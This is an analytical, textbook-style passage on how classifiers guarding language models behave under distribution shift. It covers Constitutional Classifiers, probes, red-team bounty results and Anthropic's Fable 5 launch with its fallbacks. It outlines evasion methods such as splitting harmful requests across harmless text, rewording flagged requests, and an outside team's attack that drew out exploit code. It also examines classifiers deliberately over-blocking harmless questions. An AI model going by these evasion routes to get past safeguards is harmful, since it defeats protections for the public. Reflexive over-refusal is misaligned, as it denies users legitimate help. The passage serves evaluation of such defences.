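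Google later tested that method on its much longer inputs. It missed 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 14% of long harmless inputs and 75% of harmless conversations about security. Some of these false alarms may be due to the thresholds, which Google set on short prompts. Still, a method that solved the problem at one company would have raised many false alarms on Google's inputs.

The retrained last layer performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the guarded model. However, its loss on held-out synthetic prompts was clearly worse than that of fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the shifted test. An engineer choosing a classifier by its results on the synthetic prompts would have rejected it. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger model's features generalise better to unfamiliar text.

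Nobody had attacked these classifiers directly. The human testers wrote their prompts to get past other classifiers guarding other models, so the prompts are, strictly speaking, off-policy. The miss rate might be much higher against someone who could probe the new classifiers.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published a year later by Cunningham and colleagues, describes the production system that grew out of this work. Attackers could get past the older system, which had one classifier for prompts and another for replies, by scattering a harmful request through harmless material or by getting the model to reply in terms that made sense only with the prompt. Such attacks make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one cut accuracy from 74% to 32% and another only to 49%.

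An exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the reply together, addresses both weaknesses. It took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, and later replaced that first classifier with a probe.

A probe that monitors a reply as it is generated must score every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. The researchers instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave most of the weight in training to the places where the probe assigned the highest probability of harm. The probe can then score the shared opening as harmless, while training still heavily penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange.

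The labels came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4 fine-tuned to detect harm. It scored each training exchange, and the probe was trained to reproduce these soft scores, such as 0.7, instead of yes-or-no labels. The original yes-or-no labels worked about as well. The probe and a separate small classifier made fairly different errors on attacks, and averaging their scores worked better than using either one alone. The final system combines them for exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic.

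The table shows how many high-risk attacks paid testers found against each system. An attack was high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Share of production traffic refused | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
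| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in compute is certain, but the ranking by robustness is less so. At the oldest system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk attacks, and if attempts are independent, they would produce two or fewer by chance about a fifth of the time. The results don't distinguish the last two systems, since a rate of five in 569,000 would predict 1.7 in 198,000. The guarded model, the questions and the bounties also changed between some of the tests. Nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions, in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Bounty participants hadn't found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, using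 automated tools and a lot of effort.

The refusal rates bear more directly on distribution shift. The researchers set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat's public ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. WildChat therefore overestimated both rates, but by less than a factor of three. The two production rates also differed from each other by nearly a factor of two, though the systems guarded different Claude models, so their traffic may have differed as well. A company that needs a particular refusal rate has to measure it on its own users' traffic.

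The paper compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers, which probably overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was a statistically insignificant difference between two refusal rates, so the 0.073% in the table is a fairer baseline.

All of these classifiers were trained on synthetic conversations. Cunningham and colleagues list training data "more representative of production traffic" as one possible improvement, so their results don't test the effect of on-policy data. The results do show that a classifier trained on off-policy text can reach a very low refusal rate on real traffic if its threshold is tuned.

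### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but adds classifiers to make it safe for the public. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

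In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of sessions in early data had no fallback. It also warned that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and would catch harmless requests, and that most questions about biology and chemistry would trigger a fallback for now.

In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being switched to the older model. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, says users also reported sessions that stopped in the middle of a task.

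Both the 95% and the complaints can be accurate, because the fallback rate depends on what people ask. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an education company, collected the experience of outside evaluators:

| Text | Share that triggered the classifiers |
|---|---|
| User sessions in Anthropic's early data | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | about 8% of tasks |
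| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

Vals AI also tested Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers flagged, and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference comes from flagged questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 38% of the set. The same classifiers probably flag a biology student far more often than a novelist, and an average over all sessions mostly reflects people like the novelist.

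Anthropic planned to hide one group of safeguards, which made the model less helpful to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models. It dropped the secrecy within two days of the launch, after an outcry. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company explained that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false alarms. This is an example of strategic classification. Visible blocks help attackers find the classifier's boundary, so the operator widens it and blocks more harmless users as a result.

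### A new attack and a wider margin

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger because much weaker models could do the same things.

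Before the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not cover variations on the technique. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often.

According to the same post, the classifiers flag so much harmless text because Anthropic deliberately sets them to block requests that are probably fine but slightly resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may then get an attacker answers to requests in the margin, but nothing harmful. The margin was much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

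This makes "false positive" ambiguous. Anthropic has since confirmed that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so flagging "What is protein?" was close to the intended behavior. The flag was a false positive only if the standard is whether the question could help anyone cause harm.

### What the 85% measures

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, with advice from outside experts, to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It then produced training data from the new constitution and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still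 go to an Opus model.

The rules and the training data changed together, so the 85% combines concept shift with any improvement in how well the classifier follows its rules. Two imaginary breakdowns of 1,000 old fallbacks show how little the total reveals:

| | Mostly new rules | Mostly a better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked under the old rules, allowed under the new ones | 800 | 200 |
| Mistakes under either set of rules, now corrected | 50 | 650 |
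| Still blocked | 150 | 150 |

The first column is probably closer to the truth, because Anthropic meant to block nearly all biology at launch. The company could check this by labelling one sample of requests under both constitutions and running both classifiers on it. If each classifier makes about as many errors under its own constitution, the improvement came from the change in constitution.

It is also unclear whether real traffic contributed. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false alarms, and it invites users to report wrongly blocked requests in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The company may well have learned from real requests which exceptions to write. But the training data described in the August post came from the constitution, so the update is weak evidence for training on on-policy text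 and better evidence for using such text to find out what is wrong with a policy.

Later statements make the figure even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, applies the 85% to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August post applied it to all biology fallbacks. The two agree only if nearly all the fallbacks came from elementary questions. The announcement also states that the new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives and that users of Claude Code, a programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different quantities. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, which reduces interventions even if the classifier makes as many mistakes as before.

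### How the fallbacks change the conversation

Fable 5 is also an example of a classifier altering its own inputs. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back. A user who switches back may be flagged again because the original request is still in the conversation, and Anthropic's help page suggests editing the earlier message before retrying. Fable 5's classifiers therefore receive conversations that contain another model's replies, as well as requests that users have reworded to get past them.

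The classifiers also read files, search results and the model's stored memory, so some of the text they classify comes from neither the user nor the generator. A harmless question can be flagged because of a document attached to it.

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those flagged for biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks. In strategic classification terms, this makes each probe of the classifier's decision boundary more expensive. Users whose harmless requests are blocked by mistake also pay, which may be why the company charges mainly in the categories with the fewest false alarms.

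### Limits of company evidence

Companies choose which numbers to release. Anthropic gave figures for the attack it blocked (over 99%) and the fallbacks it removed (85% and 60%), but not for the false alarms it added in July. The percentage reductions also leave out the starting rate, so people outside the company can't tell whether an 85% cut took fallbacks from, say, 40 per 1,000 sessions to 6 or from 4 to 0.6.

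Even the company can't see most of its classifiers' misses, because neither flags nor user complaints reveal them (the selective labels problem). Before the launch, participants in an outside bounty programme had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Amazon's researchers found the weakness that led to the suspension by looking for it, and reported it. For the August update, Anthropic checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on dangerous biology, but didn't publish a figure for recall. If recall had fallen from 95% to 80%, the fallback figures would have looked slightly better.

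There is also no control group. Between June and August, Anthropic withdrew the model and brought it back, changed the cybersecurity classifier, replaced the model that answers flagged biology questions, and rewrote the biology rules. Some users will also have learned to ask their biology questions elsewhere, which lowers the number of fallbacks even if the classifier stays the same.

Running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic, with one of them in shadow deployment, would remove most of these differences, but it wouldn't show how people react to being blocked. To study that, a company could randomly assign accounts to one classifier or the other for a few weeks, then compare how often each group had fallbacks, reworded requests and abandoned conversations. Every account would still have a classifier during the test. To compare how much harmful content each classifier missed,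 reviewers would also need to label a very large random sample of the exchanges it allowed.
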